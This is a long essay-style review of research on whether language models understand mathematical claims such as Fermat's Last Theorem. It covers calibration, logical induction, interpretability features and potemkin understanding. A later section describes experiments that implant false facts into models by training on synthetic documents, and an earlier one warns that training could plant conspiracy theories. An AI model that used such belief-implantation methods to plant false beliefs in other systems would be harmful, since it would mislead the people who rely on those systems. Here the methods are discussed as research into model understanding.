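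The network that learnt from players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less, which was true in the positions they could measure. They also warn that a model's ability to remove other people's errors is not evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could.

Facts differ from chess moves in that people often get them wrong in the same way. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with the easier case, in which errors are independent. They invented a set of people and places and simulated 100 experts, each of whom answered a fifth of the questions about them correctly and gave random wrong answers to the rest. After they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on what these experts wrote, it answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

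About 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer to each question, while the other 80 scatter their votes over many wrong ones. The right answer can therefore get the most votes even though each expert is wrong far more often than right. Condorcet's result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns questions with two possible answers.

If most people who write about a topic make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the majority answer. Abreu and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts but tended to write about what it knew. With enough experts, the model was almost always right. It didn't have to identify the experts, because most of its training text on each topic came from experts who knew that topic.

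In practice, the amount of text on a topic may not favour the experts. Amateurs have written many false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example. In such cases, a model has to give the experts' text more weight for some other reason.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether ordinary training leads a model to prefer reliable sources. They gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of the aliases and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which identified its source. Definitions from the reliable source agreed with the answers, so if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, xyz was a queen in the answers. Definitions from the unreliable source never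 did, so "abc" might be defined as Socrates when, according to the answers, abc had lived in the United Kingdom.

The model then trained on definitions of new aliases from both sources, without any questions. Nothing in this round rewarded it for treating the two sources differently. Yet afterwards it did better on questions about the new aliases when the definition had come from the reliable source, so in a limited sense it had learnt which source to believe.

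The effect was small, the data were artificial, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a full explanation for it. It is especially puzzling that the model, when asked directly for the name behind an alias, did better with definitions from an unfamiliar source than with definitions from the reliable one. Perhaps it had learnt to discount the unreliable source more than to rely on the reliable one, but that wouldn't explain why it did best with the unfamiliar source.

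Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested whether the model retained where a definition came from. In their main set-up, a probe on the model's internal state could not detect which source had defined the alias in the question, so the model was probably not looking up the source as it answered. A source's record can therefore affect what a model absorbs without giving the model a reason it could state later. This would not satisfy a reductionist, who requires the hearer to have that reason. It might be enough on the hybrid view, provided the source is reliable. But the source may be unreliable, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could absorb a conspiracy theory in the same way if the theory agrees with plenty of other text.

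### Probabilities for mathematical claims

In 1990 nobody knew whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, so the best sources could only report what mathematicians suspected. Under standard probability theory, those mathematicians should have been certain of the theorem whatever their evidence, because the theory assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth.

If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. This rule is hard to object to in ordinary cases. For example, rain tomorrow morning implies rain tomorrow, so rain tomorrow must be at least as likely. But a theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic alone, so any statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". The rule therefore requires us to be at least as sure of Fermat's theorem as we are that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about a digit of pi and traces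 the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

The usual defence of the rules of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept bets that are certain to lose. Suppose that in 1990 Carla is 90 per cent sure of the theorem and sells someone a ticket for 90 pence that pays £1 if it is true. She is bound to lose 10 pence, because the theorem could not have been false. But nobody, including the buyer, could have known that before the theorem was proved, so it seems wrong to call Carla irrational for not knowing it.

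In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weakening these requirements. Very roughly, the probability of B has to be at least that of A only once the person has worked out that A implies B. Carla can then be less than certain of the theorem until she sees a proof. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the weaker rule doesn't determine what probability she should choose in the meantime, so it allows both 9 per cent and 90 per cent.

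Their own answer is a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75 per cent. Every day, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders buy and sell based on the prices, and may use any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in polynomial time).

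Some prices let a trader make unlimited money. Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent $5 on shares that are now worth $10. Every share after that brings another 50 cents of profit without risk. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. Their criterion for good reasoning is that no fast trader can exploit the prices. A market that meets it is called a logical inductor, and they proved that a computer can run one.

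Nobody can calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi to check whether it is a 7, but about one digit in ten seems to be a 7, and there is no known shortcut for predicting which. If the market priced each claim that a distant digit is a 7 at 15 cents, a trader could sell one share in each of many such claims. The trader would collect 15 cents per share and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. To avoid these losses, the market eventually has to price the claims at about 10 cents. A confidence of about 10% therefore seems right, even though each claim is already either true or false.

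A logical inductor can also become confident of statements long before anyone proves them. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between G. H. Hardy, a rigorous English mathematician, and Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced brilliant results, often without proof. After Hardy had confirmed enough of Ramanujan's claims, he would have had good reason to believe the next one before he could prove it. This is another case of testimony, in which the speaker's record is the evidence. A local reductionist should accept it, because Hardy checked the earlier claims himself.

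*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, calls it a partial solution. Most of the theory's guarantees concern the long run. Someone could replace the first thousand days of prices with random numbers, and the market would still meet the criterion. So the theory doesn't determine what price Fermat's theorem should have had in 1990. The method is also far too slow to use.

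A logical inductor also doesn't guarantee that confidence in a claim about all numbers, such as Fermat's, will approach certainty as one verifies more and more cases. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can guarantee this and still end up with fully consistent beliefs.

### Two conjectures without a known counterexample

In 1769 Leonhard Euler proposed a generalisation of Fermat's claim. Just as two cubes never add up to a cube, he thought, three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power, four fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, and so on. Nobody found a counterexample for almost two hundred years. Then in 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found one with a computer:

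27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. Euler was also wrong about fourth powers. The smallest counterexample, 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴, was not found until 1988.

Fermat's claim had also gone without a counterexample, but the evidence for it was better. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to establish it for every exponent up to four million. For each prime exponent they checked a condition that rules out every solution at once, because trying values of a, b and c would never end even for a single exponent. Ribet's 1986 result also meant that any reason to believe the conjecture about elliptic curves was a reason to believe Fermat's claim.

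Even a plain search for solutions would have given them better evidence about Fermat's claim than about Euler's. Suppose fifth powers were scattered at random. Near N⁵, neighbouring fifth powers are roughly 5N⁴ apart, so, ignoring constant factors, a number of that size has a one-in-N⁴ chance of being a fifth power. Euler's equation requires choosing four numbers, and there are about N⁴ ways to choose them up to N. The search therefore makes about N⁴ attempts, each with a one-in-N⁴ chance, and it has about the same chance of success each time it doubles its range. A counterexample should eventually appear.

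Fermat's equation with exponent 5 has only two numbers to choose on the left. That gives N² pairs to try, each with the same one-in-N⁴ chance of working, so a search that has found nothing among small numbers is less and less likely to find anything as the numbers grow. The chance falls even faster with larger exponents.

This is only a rule of thumb. For cubes, it gives Fermat's equation N² attempts, each with a one-in-N² chance of success, which suggests that solutions should keep turning up. There are none, as mathematicians knew long before Wiles. The algebra of a problem can rule out solutions that chance would lead us to expect. Still, somebody in 1965 who was equally sure of both conjectures because neither had a known counterexample would have been ignoring a relevant difference between them.

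### Calibration

It is hard to say whether 90 per cent was the right confidence in a single conjecture, but we can measure how well calibrated a speaker is over a large set of answers. She is well calibrated if the answers she gives with 90 per cent confidence are right about 90 per cent of the time, and likewise for other levels of confidence.

The usual measure for language models is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

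ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. Suppose a speaker answers 100 questions. She is 90 per cent confident of 60 answers and gets 51 of them right, which is 85 per cent. She is 60 per cent confident of the other 40 and gets 30 right, which is 75 per cent. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

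The grouping affects the result. If we put all 100 answers into one group, her average confidence is 78 per cent and her accuracy is 81 per cent, so the error falls to three points. She was too sure of some answers and not sure enough of others, and the two mistakes partly cancel out.

A low calibration error doesn't show that a speaker can tell her right answers from her wrong ones, either. If she had put 81 per cent on every answer, her error would have been zero. Somebody who gives 10 per cent to each possible digit at distant places in pi is also calibrated, as far as anyone can tell, but knows nothing about any particular digit. So when researchers test a model's confidence, they also need to check whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

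Calibration also depends on which claims one counts. Buzzard's 99.9 per cent confidence in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is well calibrated if about one in a thousand claims of that kind turns out to be false. That confidence is surely too high for famous theorems that a respected mathematician has just announced, a group that includes Wiles's faulty proof of June 1993. Failures are much rarer among proofs that specialists have studied and built on for decades, but there are too few proofs like Wiles's to check whether the rate is one in a thousand.

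## What it takes for a model to have the concepts in its answer

A speaker needs the concepts in Fermat's Last Theorem, such as whole number, power and equality, to believe the theorem rather than just repeat the sentence as Anna does. Philosophers disagree about what having a concept involves, but three tests cover most of their proposals.

One test of whether someone has a concept is whether they can tell instances from non-instances. Someone who has the concept of a cube can say that 27 is a cube and 28 isn't. Another test is whether they can draw the right inferences, for example that the product of two cubes is also a cube, because a³ × b³ = (ab)³. The last test comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans (not the Evans of the GPT-3.5 dialogue), who argued in 1982 that a thinker must be able to recombine the parts of her thoughts. If she can think that 27 is a cube and that Wiles published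 his proof in 1995, she can also think that Wiles published his proof in a year that is a cube. Evans called this the generality constraint.

That last thought is false, since 12³ is 1728 and 13³ is 2197. Hardly anyone is likely to have written it down before, so a model that rejects it probably isn't recalling that it's false. The test also needs true sentences of the same kind, such as "the year was a multiple of 5", because a model that rejected every strange sentence would otherwise do just as well.

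Putting words into new sentences is little evidence on its own that a speaker has the concepts, because a simple program can do it without having any. The speaker also has to be able to sort cases and draw inferences with the new thought. People often pass one of these tests and fail another. Putnam, for example, knew that elms were trees but couldn't pick one out.

### Three kinds of understanding

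In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping its connections. They distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models, each with its own internal mechanism.

Conceptual understanding is the most basic kind of understanding. A model has it when it forms a single feature for a thing that appears under many descriptions, so that "Fermat's Last Theorem" and its French name lead to the same internal direction. Conceptual understanding also includes connections that are part of a concept's meaning, such as the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried".

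In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects features to record facts. Beckmann and Queloz describe a simplified case in which an MLP layer responds to a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature by adding an "in San Francisco" feature to the residual stream. A model can also track facts that change. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on the written moves of a board game without showing it the board or the rules. They left out all games that began with one particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, and the network still predicted legal moves in those games.

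Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes could read the state of each square of the board from the network's residual stream. The probes worked once the researchers labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, instead of by its color. When the researchers changed a disc in this internal record, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it was using the record.

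In the most advanced kind of understanding, which Beckmann and Queloz call principled understanding, a model replaces many separate facts with one procedure that generates them. Their main example is a tiny network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Given 55 and 71, which add up to 126, the correct answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right.

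It had come to treat the numbers as positions on a circle with 113 places, where adding means rotating. Leaving out some weights, its score for a possible answer c to a + b is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is how many times faster than the basic circle each circle turns. The right answer makes every term equal to 1. With k = 1 alone, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, which is too close to be safe. With k = 10 that mistake scores only 0.85, but an answer that is off by 11 now scores 0.99. Adding the two circles together gives the right answer 2 and the two mistakes about 1.85 and 1.80. The network used five such circles, and this one procedure covers all 12,769 possible sums.

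A model that says "Fermat's theorem is true" without evaluating the claim could have the first two kinds of understanding without the third. It may have features for the theorem, whole numbers and powers, and it may have linked the theorem to Wiles and to being proved. Principled understanding would also require something that explains why the theorem holds for cubes, fifth powers and every other power above two, which the model doesn't need in order to give its answer.

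The second kind isn't a perfect fit, because Beckmann and Queloz reserve it for facts that could have been otherwise, and Fermat's theorem could not have been false. But Wiles might never have proved it, and a model that learns the theorem from people's reports learns it much as it learns that Marie Curie was a physicist.

A bigger difficulty with the first kind is that a model can have a feature for every part of a claim without grasping the claim. "No solutions when n is greater than 2" and "no solutions when n is less than 2" involve nearly the same concepts, but only the first is Fermat's Last Theorem. If a model just added up its features, it would lose such differences. For example, the sum red + cube + blue + ball is the same for a red cube and a blue ball as for a blue cube and a red ball.

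Language models can avoid this problem because each token position has its own residual stream. Attention can copy "red" into the stream at "cube" and "blue" into the stream at "ball", and Beckmann and Queloz describe attention heads that link properties to objects in this way. So a model has a mechanism for combining concepts in the right arrangement, but we need separate evidence to tell whether it does this with the parts of a theorem.

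### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known evidence for conceptual understanding comes from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal vectors from a very large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and try to work out what it stands for.

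One direction seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to the name and to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages, and also to pictures of the bridge. It was therefore probably not just detecting a string of letters.

Templeton and colleagues checked what else activated the feature, since it could have represented bridges in general or famous landmarks. Similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco sometimes activated it weakly, but the strongest responses came only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. Together, these results show that the model can tell instances from non-instances for at least this one concept.

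They then held the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Before this, when asked about its physical form, Claude replied that it had none because it was an artificial intelligence. Afterwards it claimed to be the bridge and described its orange colour, towers and cables. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the model uses the feature to produce its output.

The description of the towers and cables is better evidence than the name, because it suggests the feature is connected to other things the model has learnt about the bridge. But once the model has written "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", it would probably mention cables anyway. The experiment also set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, far outside the range in which the model usually works. This shows that the feature can control an answer, but a smaller change to the feature, on a question about bridges, would better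 test whether it normally does.

Beckmann and Queloz also conclude from Claude's strange reply that a concept can be applied wrongly, so an internal state that merely correlates with the bridge isn't yet a concept of it. There has to be a difference between activating the state correctly and activating it by mistake. On one view, it is enough that people can judge the model's use of the term to be wrong. On another, the state must have the function of representing the bridge. Mollo and Millière argue that training can give it this function by keeping the states that help the model predict text.

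Claude was wrong to call itself a bridge, but the experimenters caused the mistake. A mistake made without their intervention would be more convincing. For example, if a photograph of a similar red bridge in Lisbon activated the feature, and the model then placed the photograph in San Francisco, we could say that the feature had misrepresented the bridge during normal operation.

Later work has found features that respond to a wider range of inputs. Beckmann and Queloz report that in 2025 Tarng and colleagues found a feature for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)", and to code that draws an eye. In 2026 Anthropic also reported on the J-space, a small set of internal representations that a model is poised to put into words.

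A feature may not match a human concept. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "transit infrastructure" because it responded to trains, ferries and tunnels, but it also responded to wormholes. Beckmann and Queloz cite work in which sparse autoencoders split one feature into several, and a study by Heap and colleagues in which the autoencoders found features that seemed meaningful even in networks with random weights. A list of examples that seem to fit a concept is therefore weak evidence until somebody intervenes on the feature, as Templeton and colleagues did.

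### Meaning from text alone

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They defined form as the marks or sounds themselves, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts off one of the islanders and answers in her place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing him and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out what would help.

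A current chatbot would give the islander sensible advice about the bear. This makes Bender and Koller's example less useful, since the octopus's failure was supposed to show what it lacked. It doesn't refute their argument, because people have written a great deal about bears, and a model could be repeating what tends to follow such questions.

Othello-GPT is more of a problem for Bender and Koller. It was trained only on the names of moves, and it still developed a record of the board, so form alone can give a network the structure of what the text is about. They could reply that structure isn't enough, because the same record would fit any game with the same rules and different pieces, and nothing makes it a record of an Othello board in particular.

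Charles Jin's experiments with Karel, a simple language for controlling a robot, are similarly open to disagreement. According to Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, he trained a language model on robot programs together with their inputs and outputs, and it eventually wrote correct programs for more than 90 per cent of prompts. A probe could read the simulated robot's direction from the model's internal state. To check that the probe wasn't working out the direction itself, Jin changed what the instructions meant and retrained the probe, which didn't adapt to the new meanings. But because the training data included what each program did, Bender and Koller could say that this model, like models trained on images, had more than form to learn from.

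Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen answered the question about reference in a 2024 paper, "Do Language Models' Words Refer?", drawing on the tradition of Putnam and his division of linguistic labour. People wrote "Fermat" in the text a model learns from because others had used the name before them, in a chain that goes back to the man himself. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer to him too, even if the model has only ever received text.

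It is less clear that a model belongs to the community in the required way. When a person picks up a name, she normally intends to use it for whatever others use it for, and it is controversial whether a language model has intentions. A parrot can also learn the word "Fermat" from people, but few would say that it is talking about Fermat. Unlike a parrot, though, a model can use corrections. If you tell it that the theorem excludes squares, it can use this in the rest of the conversation, as Burge's patient did with his doctor's correction.

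Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument shows at most that a model's words are about something, as Anna's words are about Fermat's theorem. That removes one reason for thinking that a model's answer is meaningless, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands the answer.

The objection from form also seems weaker for mathematics than for bears. Nobody learns what a cube number is by encountering one as a physical object. Children start with counters and fingers, but much of what Ben knows about seventh powers comes from applying rules to symbols. A model that could apply those rules to new cases would be missing less than the octopus was.

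### Correct definitions and wrong examples

If a student can define a haiku, we usually assume she can recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked whether this assumption holds for language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues begin by explaining why short exams work on people. Somebody who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define a haiku wrongly and also write haiku with the same mistake. Because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, a few good questions, which the paper calls a keystone, can rule out all of them. A person who answers the whole keystone correctly will then sort every other example correctly too. A model might misunderstand in ways that no person does, so it could answer the whole keystone correctly and still sort other examples wrongly. They named this "potemkin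 understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

They tested 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used a correct definition as the keystone. The seven models were Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. These models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues then asked them to apply the concepts they had defined, in three ways:

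- In classification, a model had to decide whether something was an example of the concept. The models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent.
- In generation, a model had to produce an example that met certain conditions. The models failed 40 per cent of the time, from 23 per cent for Claude to 62 per cent for Qwen.
- In editing, a model had to change something so that it became an example or stopped being one. The models failed 40 per cent of the time here too.

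In the study's first example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Then it completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the two words didn't rhyme.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the study never tested any people. Students memorise definitions for exams and then can't use them, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for humans. The post also criticises the published error rate for classification, 55 per cent, which Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled so that guessing would count as 100 per cent. This is a fair complaint about readability, but the post also halves the figures for generation and editing, which they had not doubled.

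Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the first objection. They tried a stricter keystone, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to be credited with the concept, and the models that passed did only modestly better on later tasks. They also published mistakes that someone who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. But they picked those mistakes to make the point, so we don't know how often people would fail the same tasks.

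The overall figures also combine very different results. Gemini and Qwen failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude made no mistakes when generating examples of psychological biases. In classification, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on about 9 per cent of game theory answers and about 41 per cent of answers on biases. The examples of biases came from Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were overreacting, and three psychologists decided the correct answers by majority. A model may understand "catastrophizing" and still disagree with two of the three psychologists about whether a stranger is doing it. For editing, about four-fifths of the answers came from game theory, so the overall rate mostly reflects that subject.

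Some generation tasks tested more than the concept. A model might have to illustrate a literary technique with a piece about friendship that used dialogue and included the word "gravity". One condition in game theory is impossible to meet if taken literally. It requires a symmetric game in which no number appears twice among the two players' payoffs, but in a symmetric game each player can get every payoff the other can. This condition affects only one of the nine game-theory concepts, so it can't explain most of the failures.

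The more interesting result, I would say if one had to choose, concerns consistency.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asked it separately whether its own output was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32 per cent of the time. Models that write a chain of thought did so much less often, about 2 per cent of the time for both DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. But R1 still failed more than half of the editing tasks, so a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong.

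*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests another explanation for the rhyme failure. People who can explain a rule can normally follow it, because the same knowledge guides both. In a model, separate mechanisms may handle the two tasks. We can't tell from GPT-4o's behaviour whether it had no mechanism for rhyming in that poem, or had one that went unused, was misapplied or was overridden by another mechanism.

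Beckmann and Queloz explain such failures similarly. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run at the same time, some of which capture a principle while others are crude shortcuts. In studies of logical arguments, for example, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms outweighed it when the premises sounded implausible.

On this view, GPT-4o may have had part of what it needed to understand rhyme, but that wouldn't make it reliable. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) suggests that we have a concept of understanding largely to pick out people whose competence we can trust and learn from. If so, it makes sense to count brittle performance against a model even when a good mechanism underlies it.

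The closest thing to a repetition on newer models is a test by Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), reported in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or replacing some words. They then asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whether each definition was correct. Most of the models caught the false versions but also rejected many correct ones, sometimes for invented reasons. Opus 4.6 was too lenient, and often accepted a definition after pointing out a problem with it.

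This tests whether models recognise definitions, which the older models produced well, but not whether they can apply them. Some of the rejections may also be reasonable, since experts dispute official definitions. The test does suggest that newer models still have trouble judging concepts consistently, but the failure rates from 2025 may no longer hold.

These results weaken Owain Evans's argument, in which a good explanation counts as a sign of understanding. They don't show that a model fails to understand Fermat's theorem, but they are a reason to ask it about 6³ + 8³ = 9³ as well as asking what the theorem says.

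### How far an implanted fact spreads

Researchers can also test whether a model understands a single claim by teaching it that claim and checking which of its other answers change. Suppose they teach a model that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. If the model understands the claim, it should say that doubling the distance makes the force eight times weaker, and its estimates of planetary orbits should change too. If it only repeats the sentence, it is in Anna's position.

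Models sometimes can't use a fact they learned in training to answer even closely related questions. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues, including Owain Evans, trained models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could say what Hawthorne had composed, but not who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*. They could answer the second question when the sentence was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference, but training had stored the fact in a form that worked in only one direction.

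In "Believe It or Not" (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested more broadly how deeply a model had absorbed an implanted fact. They checked whether the model used the fact in related questions, including estimates several steps removed, whether it stood by the fact when challenged, and whether probes found that its internal state resembled its state for facts it had learnt normally. Telling the model the fact in a prompt did not implant it deeply, and neither did directly editing the weights that seemed to store it. Training on many artificial documents written as if the fact were true often did, but the results were fragile when the fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world.

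The documents may have spelled out some of the consequences, so the model could have learnt those separately instead of inferring them. Questions several steps away make this less likely but don't rule it out. The same uncertainty applies to Fermat's theorem, because a model's training text contains many discussions of what follows from it.

Many of the implanted facts were false, so the models could not have accepted them by evaluating good evidence. But some models correctly worked out what would follow from these facts and defended them when questioned. So a model can connect a claim to much of what it has learnt, as understanding requires, without ever having had a good reason to believe it.

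## Whether the meaning is active when the answer is given

Slocum and colleagues found connections between an implanted fact and the rest of a model's knowledge, but these connections may have had no effect when the model simply stated the fact.

People also have concepts they aren't using. Suppose a friend asks Ben whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true while he is looking for his keys. He might say "yes" without thinking about powers. He still understands the theorem, because he could go on to explain it, but that understanding didn't produce his "yes".

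A model that answers "No" when asked whether the theorem is false could also do so without the theorem's meaning being active. Asking it about cubes afterwards won't show whether the meaning was active when it answered, so researchers have to examine the forward pass that produced the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to do this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They looked for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment and tested what the model uses them for. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Several of their experiments distinguish the concepts a model is using from those it merely has, though none of them includes Fermat's theorem.

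### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose researchers have saved the residual stream vector at a middle layer and want to know which words it makes the model more likely to say. The simplest method, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and multiplies the saved vector by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores. This works well near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the model stores information along different directions, so the resulting words often make no sense.

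The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by first converting the saved vector into the form used in the final layer. To find the right conversion, Gurnee and colleagues measure the effects of tiny changes. If adding 0.01 to one number at layer 40 raises a certain number in the final layer by 0.03, the rate is 3. In another text the same change might raise it by only 0.01, a rate of 1, so the average over the two texts is 2. Mathematicians call a table of such rates, one for every pair of numbers, a Jacobian matrix. The averaged matrix for layer l is

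Jₗ = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)]

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream after layer l at token position t. E stands for an average over 1,000 texts, over the positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. To read a state hₗ, one computes

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

where norm rescales the vector and W is the matrix of token scores. This gives a ranked list of the words that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later.

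Including later positions in the average matters because a model can retrieve a fact before it is needed. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of reviews that Anthropic invited. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before later words show which facts are relevant. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up soon, so a method based only on the next word can easily miss it.

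A state that represents Fermat's theorem as true makes "No" more likely when someone asks whether the theorem is false, and "Yes" more likely when someone asks whether it is true. Averaging over many texts should also largely cancel these effects and leave words that describe the state itself.

The method gives one direction per layer for each token in the vocabulary, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so one could build almost any state by combining enough of these vectors. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the states one can build by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of a state is the closest such combination. In the layers they measured, this part accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's states.

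In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens gives mostly noise. In the last few, it mainly shows the word the model is about to write. The experiments are about the layers in between.

### The part of a concept that a model can report

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they reran the prompt and replaced the state's component along the "Soccer" vector with an equal component along the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby".

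They repeated this with fourteen categories, including countries and animals, each time swapping in an item that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. The swap put the new item in the top five in 88 per cent of trials. This is not very surprising, since they had picked the J-lens vectors for their effect on words.

To test whether any other representation of a concept would work as well, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without using the lens. They asked the model to "Tell me about" a concept, saved its state just before the reply, and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into its J-space part, which typically held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. They rescaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps, which succeeded in 59 per cent of trials with the J-space part and 5 per cent with the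 rest.

Even that 5 per cent seems to have depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so that later layers could not write the concept back into it, swapping the rest of the vector had no effect.

Most of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little influence on whether it can name the concept at that moment. An ordinary probe that detects "cube" in the model's state when it answers "No" might be reading the other 93 per cent, and its result would then be weak evidence about whether the model was ready to say anything about cubes.

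### Active concepts that don't affect the output

A model can also have a concept active while it writes about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied the sentence as usual. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, "nine" in later ones, and "seven" in still later ones. The last few layers showed only "edly", the end of the word.

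Reading "nine" before "seven" shows that an idea can be active during a forward pass without affecting the word that comes out, but it would take an intervention to prove that the model got the seven from the nine. Similarly, if a researcher found "cube" in the lens just before "No", she would still have to test whether it contributed to the answer.

She would also have to make sure that her own prompt hadn't activated the concept. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to ignore a concept, it still appeared in the J-space more often than when they didn't mention it, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. In some versions of the test, merely mentioning a concept activated it almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it.

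Association can have the same effect. After the model read the single word "shark" in a list, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". "Theorem" might bring up "proof" in the same way, whatever the theorem is about.

### One concept in several questions

The France experiment is better evidence that a model uses a concept in its answers. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about France's capital, language and continent. When they swapped the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China", the answers became Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, also reports that the answer to a question about currency became the yuan.

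The model seems to have one representation of the country that it can combine with different questions. If it had stored a separate link from "France" to each answer, the same edit would probably not have changed all four correctly. Combining one representation with different questions is close to what Gareth Evans's generality constraint requires, although all these combinations are familiar.

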